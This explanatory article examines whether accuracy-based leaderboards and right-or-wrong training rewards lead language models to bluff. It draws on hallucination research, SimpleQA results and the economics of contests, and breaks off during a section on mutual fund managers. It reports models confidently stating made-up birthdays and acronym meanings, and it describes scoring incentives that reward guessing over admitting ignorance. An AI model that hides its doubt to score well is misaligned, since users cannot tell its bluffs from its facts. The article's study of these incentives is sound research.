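# Do accuracy leaderboards and right-or-wrong rewards teach AI models to bluff?

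## How models are scored, trained and ranked

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write programs and hold conversations. They sometimes make things up in the same assured tone they use for facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave the dates 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn.

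Kalai and his co-authors, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that language models bluff partly because of how they are tested. Developers compare models on tests where a right answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, and many train models with rewards that follow the same rule. A student taking such an exam would guess. A second argument comes from economics. People whose pay depends on their rank, or on reaching a threshold, often take gambles they would otherwise refuse. Whether either argument applies to language models depends on how they are scored, trained and ranked.

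### Scores and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The usual rule is accuracy scoring, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention (any reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know"). A leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores.

Suppose that two models take a test of 100 factual questions. Both know the answers to 60 of them. On each of the other 40, both can narrow the field to four possible answers and no further, so a guess has one chance in four of being right. One model abstains on all 40. The other picks one of the four each time and states it as plainly as the answers it knows. With average luck, their score sheets look like this:

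| | Abstaining model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong | 0 | 30 |
| No answer | 40 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Right minus wrong | 60 | 40 |

An accuracy leaderboard puts the guessing model ten points ahead, although it contains no knowledge that the other lacks. It also gives users 30 false statements, which they cannot distinguish by wording from the 70 true ones. Subtracting one point per wrong answer, as in the table's last line, reverses the ranking.

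Two OpenAI models resemble this invented pair. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left only 2.6% unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a correct answer earned one point and an error lost one, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. A model that never answered would beat both with zero. The accuracy gap is also weak evidence of a difference in what the models know. When the researchers added an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's barely changed, at 20.2%.

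Many benchmarks use accuracy as their main measure. Of ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues took from influential leaderboards, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave a little. Several of the ten used another language model to grade answers. Such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, so a model can earn the point for a made-up answer without guessing correctly.

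Measures other than accuracy can put different models first. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a public leaderboard for factual knowledge, reports three measures. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, so the guessing model in the invented example would have a rate of 100% and the abstaining model a rate of zero.

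### What counts as a bluff

A bluff is a specific answer that a model states as known even though the answer is unlikely to be right. "Possibly 15 June, but I am not sure" is a guess rather than a bluff because it expresses doubt. If a model has grounds only for "sometime in autumn", answering "September 30" is a bluff. A bluff can also turn out to be true. In the invented example, the guessing model bluffs 40 times and is right ten of those times.

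An honest mistake is different because the model has good grounds for its confidence but is wrong. If a false date appears in hundreds of training documents, a model may give that date every time and assign it a high probability. Changing the reward for guessing would not remove this kind of error.

Researchers use the broader term "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood, whatever its cause, and for output that contradicts the user's prompt. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this failure to a poor fit between model and task, since language models process text in chunks of several letters. A narrower term, "confabulation", is closer to bluffing. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for cases where a model answers without enough knowledge and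 its answers change arbitrarily from one run to the next, as the three birthdays did.

A deliberate lie requires more than a bluff, because a liar believes one thing and asserts another. A model that bluffs about a birthday has no better date to give, and its answer may even be the most likely one available to it. The fault is that it doesn't express doubt. Bluffing in this sense requires no intention to mislead, so an experimenter can measure it without settling what goes on inside the model.

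The measurement does require some estimate of the model's chance of being right. One way to get it is to repeat the question and see whether the answers agree. Another is to ask the model for a number and check the numbers against the results. A model has good calibration if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, much as a good weather forecaster sees rain on seven out of ten of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Suppose that a model gives 100 answers, 20 at each of five levels of confidence:

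| Stated confidence | Right, out of 20 | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70% | 12 | 60% | 10 points |
| 80% | 12 | 60% | 20 points |
| 90% | 13 | 65% | 25 points |

The expected calibration error is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Here each level has the same number of answers, so the error is 12 points, or 0.12 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) computes it the same way, using ten bands of confidence. The model in the table is overconfident, and its overconfidence grows as its stated confidence rises.

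Calibration error does not count bluffs, however. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, give each answer 0% confidence, and have a calibration error of zero. The error would be as high as possible if the model gave 0% confidence to answers that were all correct. Measuring calibration error also requires a numerical confidence, which ordinary answers rarely include, so researchers have to ask for one. A model may give a user an answer without hedging, then report 30% confidence in it when a researcher asks.

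### Training on right-or-wrong rewards

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has become a central post-training method. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe, introduced the name, and *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant post-training recipe for mathematical reasoning.

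RLVR needs questions whose answers a program can check. The checking program may compare a number with a stored solution, run a piece of code against tests, or verify a formal proof. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, with some randomness, so that the answers differ.
2. The program checks each one and returns a reward, typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is anything else.
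3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that answers like the rewarded ones become more likely.

For example, a model might be sampled eight times on the question "What is 17 times 24?" If three answers end in 408, the correct result, those three get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. The model is then adjusted so that it is a little more likely to write solutions like those three. Over many thousands of questions, these small adjustments add up to a large change in what the model does.

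Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm for the last step. The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced it for a mathematics model. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so a correct answer gets more credit when most of the others are wrong than when most are right. The exact formula for that comparison affects whether the algorithm itself favours risk.

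Like accuracy scoring, the binary reward gives no credit for abstaining. If one of the eight answers had been "I don't know", it would have received 0 like the wrong ones, and the update would have made it less likely too. Damani and colleagues point out that the reward doesn't distinguish a confident correct answer from a lucky guess, or an abstention from an error. The reward usually doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer either. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, received one reward for a correct final answer and one for the right format, but none for the quality of its reasoning.

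That doesn't settle how much such training teaches models to guess in practice. A model can work out the answers to arithmetic problems. A blind guess is right one time in four on a multiple-choice question with four options, but almost never when the answer is a three-digit number.

### Where a payoff could turn a model into a gambler

Guessing on a test is often not gambling, so the term needs care. Suppose someone can choose between 50 dollars for certain and a ticket with a one-in-five chance of winning 200 dollars, which is worth 40 dollars on average. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, takes the 50. A risk-seeking person may prefer the ticket, because they accept a lower average in return for a wider spread of outcomes.

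Now suppose that the person owes 150 dollars by tonight and that any smaller sum is useless. The certain 50 is now worthless, so even a risk-neutral person takes the ticket. This is an all-or-nothing payoff, which gives a fixed reward for reaching a threshold and nothing for falling short, even slightly. A rank-based payoff, which depends on one's place among competitors and ignores the size of the lead, can have a similar effect on someone who is behind. In both cases the payoff, not temperament, makes people act as if they liked risk.

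The contest argument isn't needed to explain why the guessing model in the invented test guesses. If all 40 of its guesses were wrong, it would still score 60 and tie with the abstaining model. A wrong guess loses no points under accuracy scoring, so a risk-neutral test-taker guesses because doing so raises its average score. The scoring and contest arguments therefore predict some of the same behaviour for different reasons. A penalty for errors addresses the incentive described by the scoring argument, but a contestant who needs first place may still have strong reason to gamble.

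Payoffs can act on a language model in three places, and the would-be gambler is different in each.

On a single question, the model itself chooses whether to answer or abstain. The scoring rule can affect that choice only if the model has some information about the scoring or has learned to treat every question as an exam. Models do respond to stated rules. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit, the share of questions it left unanswered fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. But users seldom state a scoring rule, so this result does not explain why a model would bluff in an ordinary conversation.

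During training, an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. If guesses earn reward more often than abstentions do, the model learns to guess more, even though nobody has weighed the odds. The algorithm might also give extra weight to rare successes, which would push the model towards long shots. A model trained this way could bluff even when its answers aren't scored and it has been given no scoring rule.

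A company trains many versions of a model, with different data and methods, and its staff pick one to release. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores influence these choices throughout development. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's own summary of the research, says that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. If first place brings far more customers and attention than fifth, a developer may prefer a version that bluffs, even if no training update directly rewarded bluffing.

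Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, similarly distinguishes the training signal from the selection of models by benchmark. He adds a third level, the decision about how to deploy a finished product, where a wrong medical or legal answer does harm. He also notes that the levels can overlap. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has been used both to rank models and to train them, so one scoring rule can affect both.

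Scoring can affect a model's answer, its training or its developer's choices, and each calls for different evidence and different remedies. A scoring rule written in the prompt can change an answer immediately without changing the model's training. A new reward changes what the next model learns, and a new leaderboard matters only if developers care about their rank. The question is whether the all-or-nothing reward for a correct answer or the leaderboard's reward for a high rank favors bluffing, and through which of these routes.

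## The case that accuracy scoring makes guessing the best strategy

A guess can only help on a test that gives no points for either a blank or a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang turned this idea into a short theorem and combined it with an explanation of how language models come to produce false statements. They published this work as a preprint in September 2025 and, with experiments added, in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that pretraining produces a model that makes things up about certain kinds of fact, and that accuracy scoring then gives developers a reason not to train the model to stop.

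### Why abstaining is never optimal

In a theorem called Observation 1, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never has the highest expected score on a question where every reply is graded 1 or 0. The test-taker chooses from a finite list of replies, some of which are abstentions. All abstentions score 0, and at least one other reply scores 1. The test-taker knows these rules but not which reply earns the point, and the result holds whatever they believe about that.

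The proof is short enough that the preprint calls it trivial. The test-taker knows that at least one reply earns the point, so the chances it assigns to the replies must add up to at least 1 (the sum can be higher because a grader may accept several replies). The list of replies is finite, so at least one of them must have a chance above zero. That reply can't be an abstention, because abstentions always score 0. Its expected score equals its chance of earning the point, so it is higher than the expected score for abstaining.

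The expected score from a guess varies widely. Someone who knows nothing about a person's birthday has one chance in 365 of guessing it, so the expected score is about 0.003 points. Knowing that the birthday is in autumn raises this to about 0.011. A blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options has an expected score of 0.25, while a blind attempt to repair a large program has an expected score of almost zero. Ravikumar similarly argues that random guessing beats abstaining on multiple-choice tests even for a model that knows nothing, whereas on open questions the model needs some inkling of the answer. Observation 1 shows that the incentive favors guessing on every such question, but not how strong that incentive is.

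Under accuracy scoring, a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining, so even a risk-averse test-taker should guess. Once wrong answers lose points, a guess can score worse than abstaining. For example, if a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses one, a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right has an expected score of −0.5, while abstaining scores zero.

Observation 1 doesn't cover questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. Kalai and colleagues mention BBQ, a test of social bias that describes two people fleeing a crime scene and asks who was probably responsible. The description doesn't identify the culprit, so the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

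Guessing also differs from bluffing, which involves hiding doubt. Observation 1 compares answering with abstaining and doesn't cover tone. If a grader gives "possibly 15 June" the same mark as "15 June", hiding doubt doesn't raise a model's score. Being specific does, because "sometime in autumn" earns no point when the answer key contains a date. Accuracy scoring therefore favours specific answers however graders treat hedging, but it favours a confident tone only where they mark hedged answers down.

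### Where false statements begin

Language models make things up before anyone scores them on a benchmark. A base model has been through only pretraining, which teaches it to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues argue that it would produce falsehoods even if every document in its training data were true. This needs proof because a model could easily avoid errors by replying "I don't know" to everything or reciting its training documents word for word. Either model would be bad at matching the whole range of text that the documents came from, which is the goal of pretraining.

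The proof links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the source of the training data and half of them plausible errors picked at random. The task is to sort the pile into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting, after a fashion, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

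error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes something false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the source.

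Sorting can go wrong in two ways, and each leads to false output. If the model accepts a false statement, it must write that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, which gives the factor of 2. If the model rejects many true statements and δ is small, it must still place about as much probability below the cut-off as the source does. The few true statements there can account for only a little of that probability, so most of it falls on false ones.

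Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling down all their probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, so further training should make that correction. A small δ is a weaker condition than a low expected calibration error because it concerns only one cut-off.

So whatever makes true statements hard to tell from false ones also makes a base model write false ones. Spelling follows patterns, so base models seldom misspell. Some errors occur because a model is too crude to capture a pattern. Language models of the 1980s often chose each word by looking only at the previous two. After "out of", such a model can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and if the two are equally common it will be wrong at least half the time. Other errors involve facts such as birthdays, which have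 no pattern for even a good model to find.

Errors on facts of this kind can be quantified. Kalai and Vempala proved the original result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the later work extends it to models that answer questions and may abstain. The original proof relies on an estimation method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose that the training data mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and that 200 of these mentions concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person. The next mention from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of concerning someone new.

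A base model that imitates its source will give birthdays for people whose dates are missing from its training data about as often as the source does. It can only guess these dates, so it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. This is an average weighted by how often the source mentions each person. The model will hardly ever get Einstein's birthday wrong, but it will almost always be wrong about someone whose birthday was not in the data.

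The exact guarantee is weaker for small amounts of data. With N training examples, and with probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least the share seen once, minus 2/364 for birthdays, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ. If the share is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. But the 20% estimate is close to the truth even with a million examples. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every date it has seen and picks the others at random. With a million examples, its error rate is at most about 21%, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

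Training on documents that contain "I don't know" doesn't remove the problem. A base model learns to abstain on a given question about as often as its sources did, and gaps in the sources' knowledge don't show which facts the model itself has missed.

Simulations support the link. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns varied the share of facts that appeared once, and errors rose roughly linearly with it. They also gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, which made calibration worse, as the theory would suggest, and in some cases halved the errors. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that simple counts of the training data can be used to estimate error rates if the model is well enough calibrated. *Innovation* (2026) separates the original theorem's claim that a calibrated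 model must make some errors, which holds if the unseen share is larger than a correction term, from its claim that the error rate roughly equals that share.

The share of facts seen once is a poor guide to some other errors. Books and articles are usually mentioned several times, in catalogues, on authors' web pages and in other works' references, yet language models have been known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model stores titles poorly, whereas a simple database would store them reliably. For country capitals, which all appear many times, the minimum error rate it predicts is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

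This argument doesn't involve a benchmark or a reward, and it doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never make anything up. Such a program isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, and post-training can give up that kind of calibration too. The theorem therefore explains where the false statements come from, but not why later training hasn't removed them.

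### How scoring could keep them alive

In November 2025 the researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. All three had extensive post-training, and each made up a different answer. GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Developers have methods that reduce such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scoring penalizes their use. If a model abstains on questions that it would otherwise get right one time in ten, it loses a point for every ten abstentions, and an accuracy leaderboard gives it no credit for the nine errors it avoided. When the researchers added a simple consistency check to four leading models, errors and accuracy both fell in all four.

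Kalai and colleagues contrast this with the harmless habit some models had of beginning too many replies with "Certainly". A single test can discourage that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's score on other tests, but abstaining lowers its score on most of them. Suppose a developer averages ten tests, and on each of them a model is unsure of 20% of the questions and would guess a quarter of those correctly. Guessing adds 5 points on each of nine accuracy tests and loses 10 points on the tenth, which subtracts a point per error. The model's average is still 3.5 points higher than if it had abstained. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the main benchmarks, and think that extra tests for hallucination won't be enough.

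The ten benchmarks that they surveyed came from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025:

| Benchmark | Material | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | 23 varied hard tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
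| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with a stored answer | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a stored answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert questions | Multiple choice or match | None |
| IFEval | Detailed writing instructions | Check of each instruction | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems | Program passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | Real user requests | Ten-point rating by a model | Partial |

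Even WildBench may score a made-up answer above "I don't know". Its grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which describes "I don't know" fairly well. A fair reply with some issues gets 5 or 6 points, and the instructions list hallucinations among the possible issues.

The survey shows that the incentive was widespread on well-known leaderboards, but its sample is small and hand-picked, and it doesn't weight the benchmarks by their influence on developers. One of the four leaderboards, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating in 2025. The strength of the incentive also varies within the table, since a blind guess can earn points on GPQA but hardly ever does on SWE-bench. More recently, Ravikumar checked four older benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, and found that none gave credit for abstaining either.

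### Knowledge and willingness to guess

An accuracy score mixes what a model knows with how readily it guesses. The full results of the two SimpleQA runs by Kalai and colleagues, with and without the instruction to make a best guess, help to separate them:

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
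| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini leads GPT-5-mini by 4.6 points. When both models guess at nearly everything, GPT-5-mini leads by 1.6 points. Chance would not readily explain either difference. The older model, o4-mini, therefore led because it was more willing to guess, not because it knew more.

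The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer another 61.7% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about as accurate as before, it got roughly 9% of the additional questions right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. So it had mostly abstained on questions it was likely to get wrong, and an accuracy leaderboard gives no credit for that ability.

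GPT-5-mini was still wrong in more than half of the answers it gave. Some of these errors may be bluffs and others honest mistakes, but we can't tell which without a measure of the model's confidence. The pattern seems robust. In an earlier run that Kalai and colleagues cite in OpenAI's summary, the reasoning version of GPT-5-mini got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong.

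### From the best strategy to actual behaviour

Observation 1 describes what a test-taker should do to maximise its score, but it doesn't show that any language model guesses for that reason. For scoring to be the cause, developers or training algorithms must favour versions of a model that score higher on these tests, and those versions must score higher partly because they guess more. The guessing must also carry over to unscored conversations.

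Kalai and colleagues assert the first of these links, but they don't study how a developer chooses between candidate versions or train models under different scoring rules to see which ones bluff. Their experiments change the prompt given to finished models. Vempala presented the research in a 2025 talk, before the *Nature* article added those experiments, and described it as "entirely theoretical". In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations encourage guessing but concede that they "do not directly cause hallucinations".

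The SimpleQA pair offers some evidence against a strong version of the claim. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though the newer model abstained far more often and scored lower on accuracy. Ravikumar, who supports changing the benchmarks, accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention through post-training without waiting for that change. Even if nearly every leaderboard rewards guessing, developers can have stronger reasons to want a model that admits ignorance.

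## The case from economics that contests make people gamble

The scoring argument explains guesses that raise a test-taker's average score. Economists who study contests explain why people take gambles that lower their average score to improve their chance of coming first.

### From pay by rank to a choice of risk

The theory began as an attempt to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though their skills do not. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) proposed that the president's salary is a prize that makes everyone below work harder. In their model, two workers compete for a fixed winner's prize and a fixed loser's prize. Each worker's output is the sum of skill, which takes effort to acquire, and luck. The worker with the higher output wins, and the margin of victory does not affect pay. With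 suitable prizes, risk-neutral workers put as much effort into acquiring skill as they would if the firm paid them for their output. The same is true if each worker has to beat a fixed standard instead of a rival, so the model covers all-or-nothing payoffs as well as rank-based ones.

Workers in Lazear and Rosen's model cannot choose how much luck affects their output, but later economists added that choice. Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, credit Bronars with the first analysis of it, in 1986. In his model, a player who is behind tends to choose a risky strategy to catch up, while the leader prefers a safe one.

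In 2002 Hvide showed that even evenly matched contestants may want more luck. In Lazear and Rosen's model, skill is worth acquiring only as far as it improves the chance of winning, and luck weakens that link. Suppose each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. In an even contest, an extra tenth of a point of skill then raises a worker's chance of winning from 50% to about 52.8%. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the same improvement raises it to only 50.9%. If both workers make the outcome more random, they can therefore put in less effort and each still win half the time. When they can add risk without penalty, Hvide's contestants take as much risk and make as little effort as they can.

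### Why a trailing contestant wants spread

Now suppose that the contestants are unequal. A challenger's score is 2 points below the leader's on average. Both scores follow bell curves, they are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Either contestant can switch to a gamble that raises the standard deviation of their own score to 3. The challenger's chance of winning is then:

| | Challenger plays safe | Challenger gambles | Challenger gambles and loses a further point on average |
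|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays safe | 8% | 26% | 17% |
| Leader gambles | 26% | 32% | 24% |

Against a leader who plays safe, the gamble more than triples the challenger's chance of winning. It still doubles that chance if it lowers the challenger's score by a point on average, and it remains worthwhile until the average loss reaches almost 2.5 points. Losing by ten points is no worse than losing by two, so the gamble's extra bad outcomes don't hurt the challenger, while some of its extra good outcomes win the prize.

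The leader should instead play safe whatever the challenger does, because in every column the challenger wins more often when the leader gambles. An ordinary result is already enough for the leader to win, so a wider spread of results mostly creates new ways to lose.

A fixed bar, such as an exam's pass mark, has the same effect. A candidate whose average is 2 points below the bar passes about 2% of the time if their scores have a standard deviation of 1, and about 25% of the time if it is 3. The payoff resembles a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price. If the share price falls below the set price, the owner doesn't buy, so a deeper fall costs nothing more. But an ordinary option pays more the further the share price rises, so every owner benefits from a wider spread of possible prices. A pass is worth the same however high the score, so a candidate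 whose average is 2 points above the bar does better by playing safe, passing about 98% of the time with a standard deviation of 1 and about 75% with a standard deviation of 3.

Risk aversion doesn't weaken these incentives. A contest with one prize has only two outcomes, winning and losing, so cautious and reckless contestants both do best by maximizing their chance of winning. This changes if making their results more variable takes effort, or if a very poor result brings a separate punishment.

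The leader's preference for safety also depends on the gambles being independent. If the same luck raised or lowered both scores equally, a leader who copied the challenger's gamble would keep the 2-point lead and always win. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, analysed two-person contests in which each player chooses a safe or a risky strategy, and the outcomes of the risky strategies can be correlated to any degree. They found that the best choice depends on this correlation and on the size of any lead. Participants in their laboratory experiment mostly behaved as their model predicted.

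### Continuing a losing gamble

Seel and Strack showed in 2013 that contestants who start even may also keep a losing project going. Embrey, Seel and Reiss described and tested the 2013 model in *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (2024). Two managers each run a project whose value moves up and down at random but falls on average. Each sees only their own project and can stop it at any moment, which fixes its value. A project that reaches zero is bankrupt. The manager who stops at the higher value wins a fixed prize.

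If both managers stopped immediately, they would tie and each would win half the time. But either could do better by holding out for a small gain. In one version of the experiment, the value starts at 15 and moves by 1 at each step, with a 47% chance of going up. A manager who waits until it reaches either 16 or zero has about an 87% chance of reaching 16 first and beating a rival who stopped at 15, even though the average final value of this plan is only about 13.9. The rival can reply by holding out for 17, and so on, until both managers are choosing their stopping points at random, with odds that neither can exploit.

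Unlike the challenger's long shot, this gamble usually wins by a little and occasionally loses everything. The model also predicts that the waste is greatest when the project is moderately bad, because gambling wastes little if the value falls very slowly, and managers hardly gamble if it falls fast.

### What people do in the laboratory

Embrey and colleagues recruited 240 students at Maastricht University and gave each of them one of three projects, which fell slowly, moderately or steeply. Every student played ten rounds against a rival for a prize of 1.50 euros. In ten other rounds the student had no rival, and the chance of winning the same prize was the final value divided by 30. Stopping at 15 then gave a 50% chance, and continuing could only lower it on average. Anyone who gambled solely to beat a rival should have stopped at once in these rounds. In the last five rounds of each kind,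 the students did this:

| Chance of a rise at each step | Kept going, with a rival | Kept going, alone | Average final value, with a rival | Average final value, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 96% | 95% | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| 47% | 82% | 79% | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| 33.75% | 26% | 36% | 14.7 | 14.4 |

Students behaved almost identically with and without a rival to beat. Most gambled unless the decline was steep, and the moderately bad project led to the most waste. This pattern fits the theory, so the rounds with a rival, taken alone, would have overstated the effect of the prize. Embrey and colleagues conclude that people also gambled for reasons of their own, such as enjoying it, and that with the steepest decline the contest may even have dampened this urge.

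*No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) found that students gambled in contests even though this reduced their chance of winning. The experiment gave 192 students in Stavanger 100 tokens each per round and let them bet any number of them on a lottery with a one-in-five chance of winning. In most groups, a winning bet paid four times the stake. Whoever had the most tokens in a group after the lottery won a cash prize. The best strategy was to bet nothing, because in a group of four, a student who bets less than the others wins whenever all three rivals lose their bets, which happens 51% of the time, while a student who relies on the lottery usually loses.

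The average bet was still 18 tokens in groups of two and 37 in groups of four. In groups of four that learned the winner's total after each round, the average rose to about 50, and about nine students in ten bet something in the first round. Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people associate winning with daring, so competition makes them take risks even when the payoff favours caution. The result supports the claim that contests make people gamble, but weakens the claim that people do so because a wider spread of results raises their expected payoff.

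A cleaner test of the payoff is to change the prizes and leave everything else alone. Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Winning ways*, did this with 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student built a lottery over possible scores from 0 to 50 by placing 100 markers on a scale, and the computer drew the student's score from it. The average score could be at most 9. A student could put every marker on 9 and get that score for certain, or pay for some high scores by accepting low ones. Spread therefore cost nothing on average. In five versions of the contest, four students competed for prizes that always added up to 400:

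| Prizes, from last place to first | Standard deviation predicted | Standard deviation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Students chose more than twice as much spread in their scores when the winner took nearly everything as when only last place lost out. In the winner-take-all contest, they favoured many low scores and a few very high ones. When only last place lost out, they preferred to be slightly above average most of the time, even though this meant an occasional very low score. With one large prize for the winner, the standard deviation rose from 6.2 in contests between two students to 9.2 in contests among four. However, a contest with three winners out of six produced no more spread than one with a single winner out of two, although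 the theory predicted that it would.

Unlike the students in Wuhan, who could add spread for free, participants in *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) had to pay for it. They competed in groups of three, and each could pay to raise their average score, to widen its spread, or both. When the winner took the whole prize of 360 Danish crowns, participants spent substantial sums on spread, even though it didn't raise their average. They spent less on spread when the top two shared the money and the last got nothing. The winner-take-all prize didn't produce significantly more effort. The people who invested most in their average also tended to invest most in spread, so a firm that dismissed employees for gambling might lose its hardest workers.

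Results from students may not apply to people who compete for a living. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Payment by rank increased risk-taking among professionals who were doing badly and among students. Merely showing people a ranking affected only the professionals. A later study, *Social motives and risk-taking in investment decisions*, notes that these rankings were anonymous and carried no reward, which suggests the professionals were motivated by pride rather than money. However, Embrey and colleagues observe that taking more risk in these experiments also raised the expected return. The professionals accepted more variable returns to improve their rank, but they didn't have to accept a lower average return.

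Information about rivals can matter as much as the prize. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, found that the effect of relative pay on risk-taking depended critically on whether participants could see their peers' strategies and results. That fits the Stavanger experiment, where learning the winner's total led participants to bet more.

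### Fund managers and weightlifters

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from mutual funds. Investors put a lot of money into the funds at the top of the annual rankings but withdraw much less from those at the bottom, so a manager who is behind in the summer has a reason to gamble. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) recounts that Brown, Harlow and Starks argued in 1996 that such managers would increase risk in the second half of the year, and found that they did.

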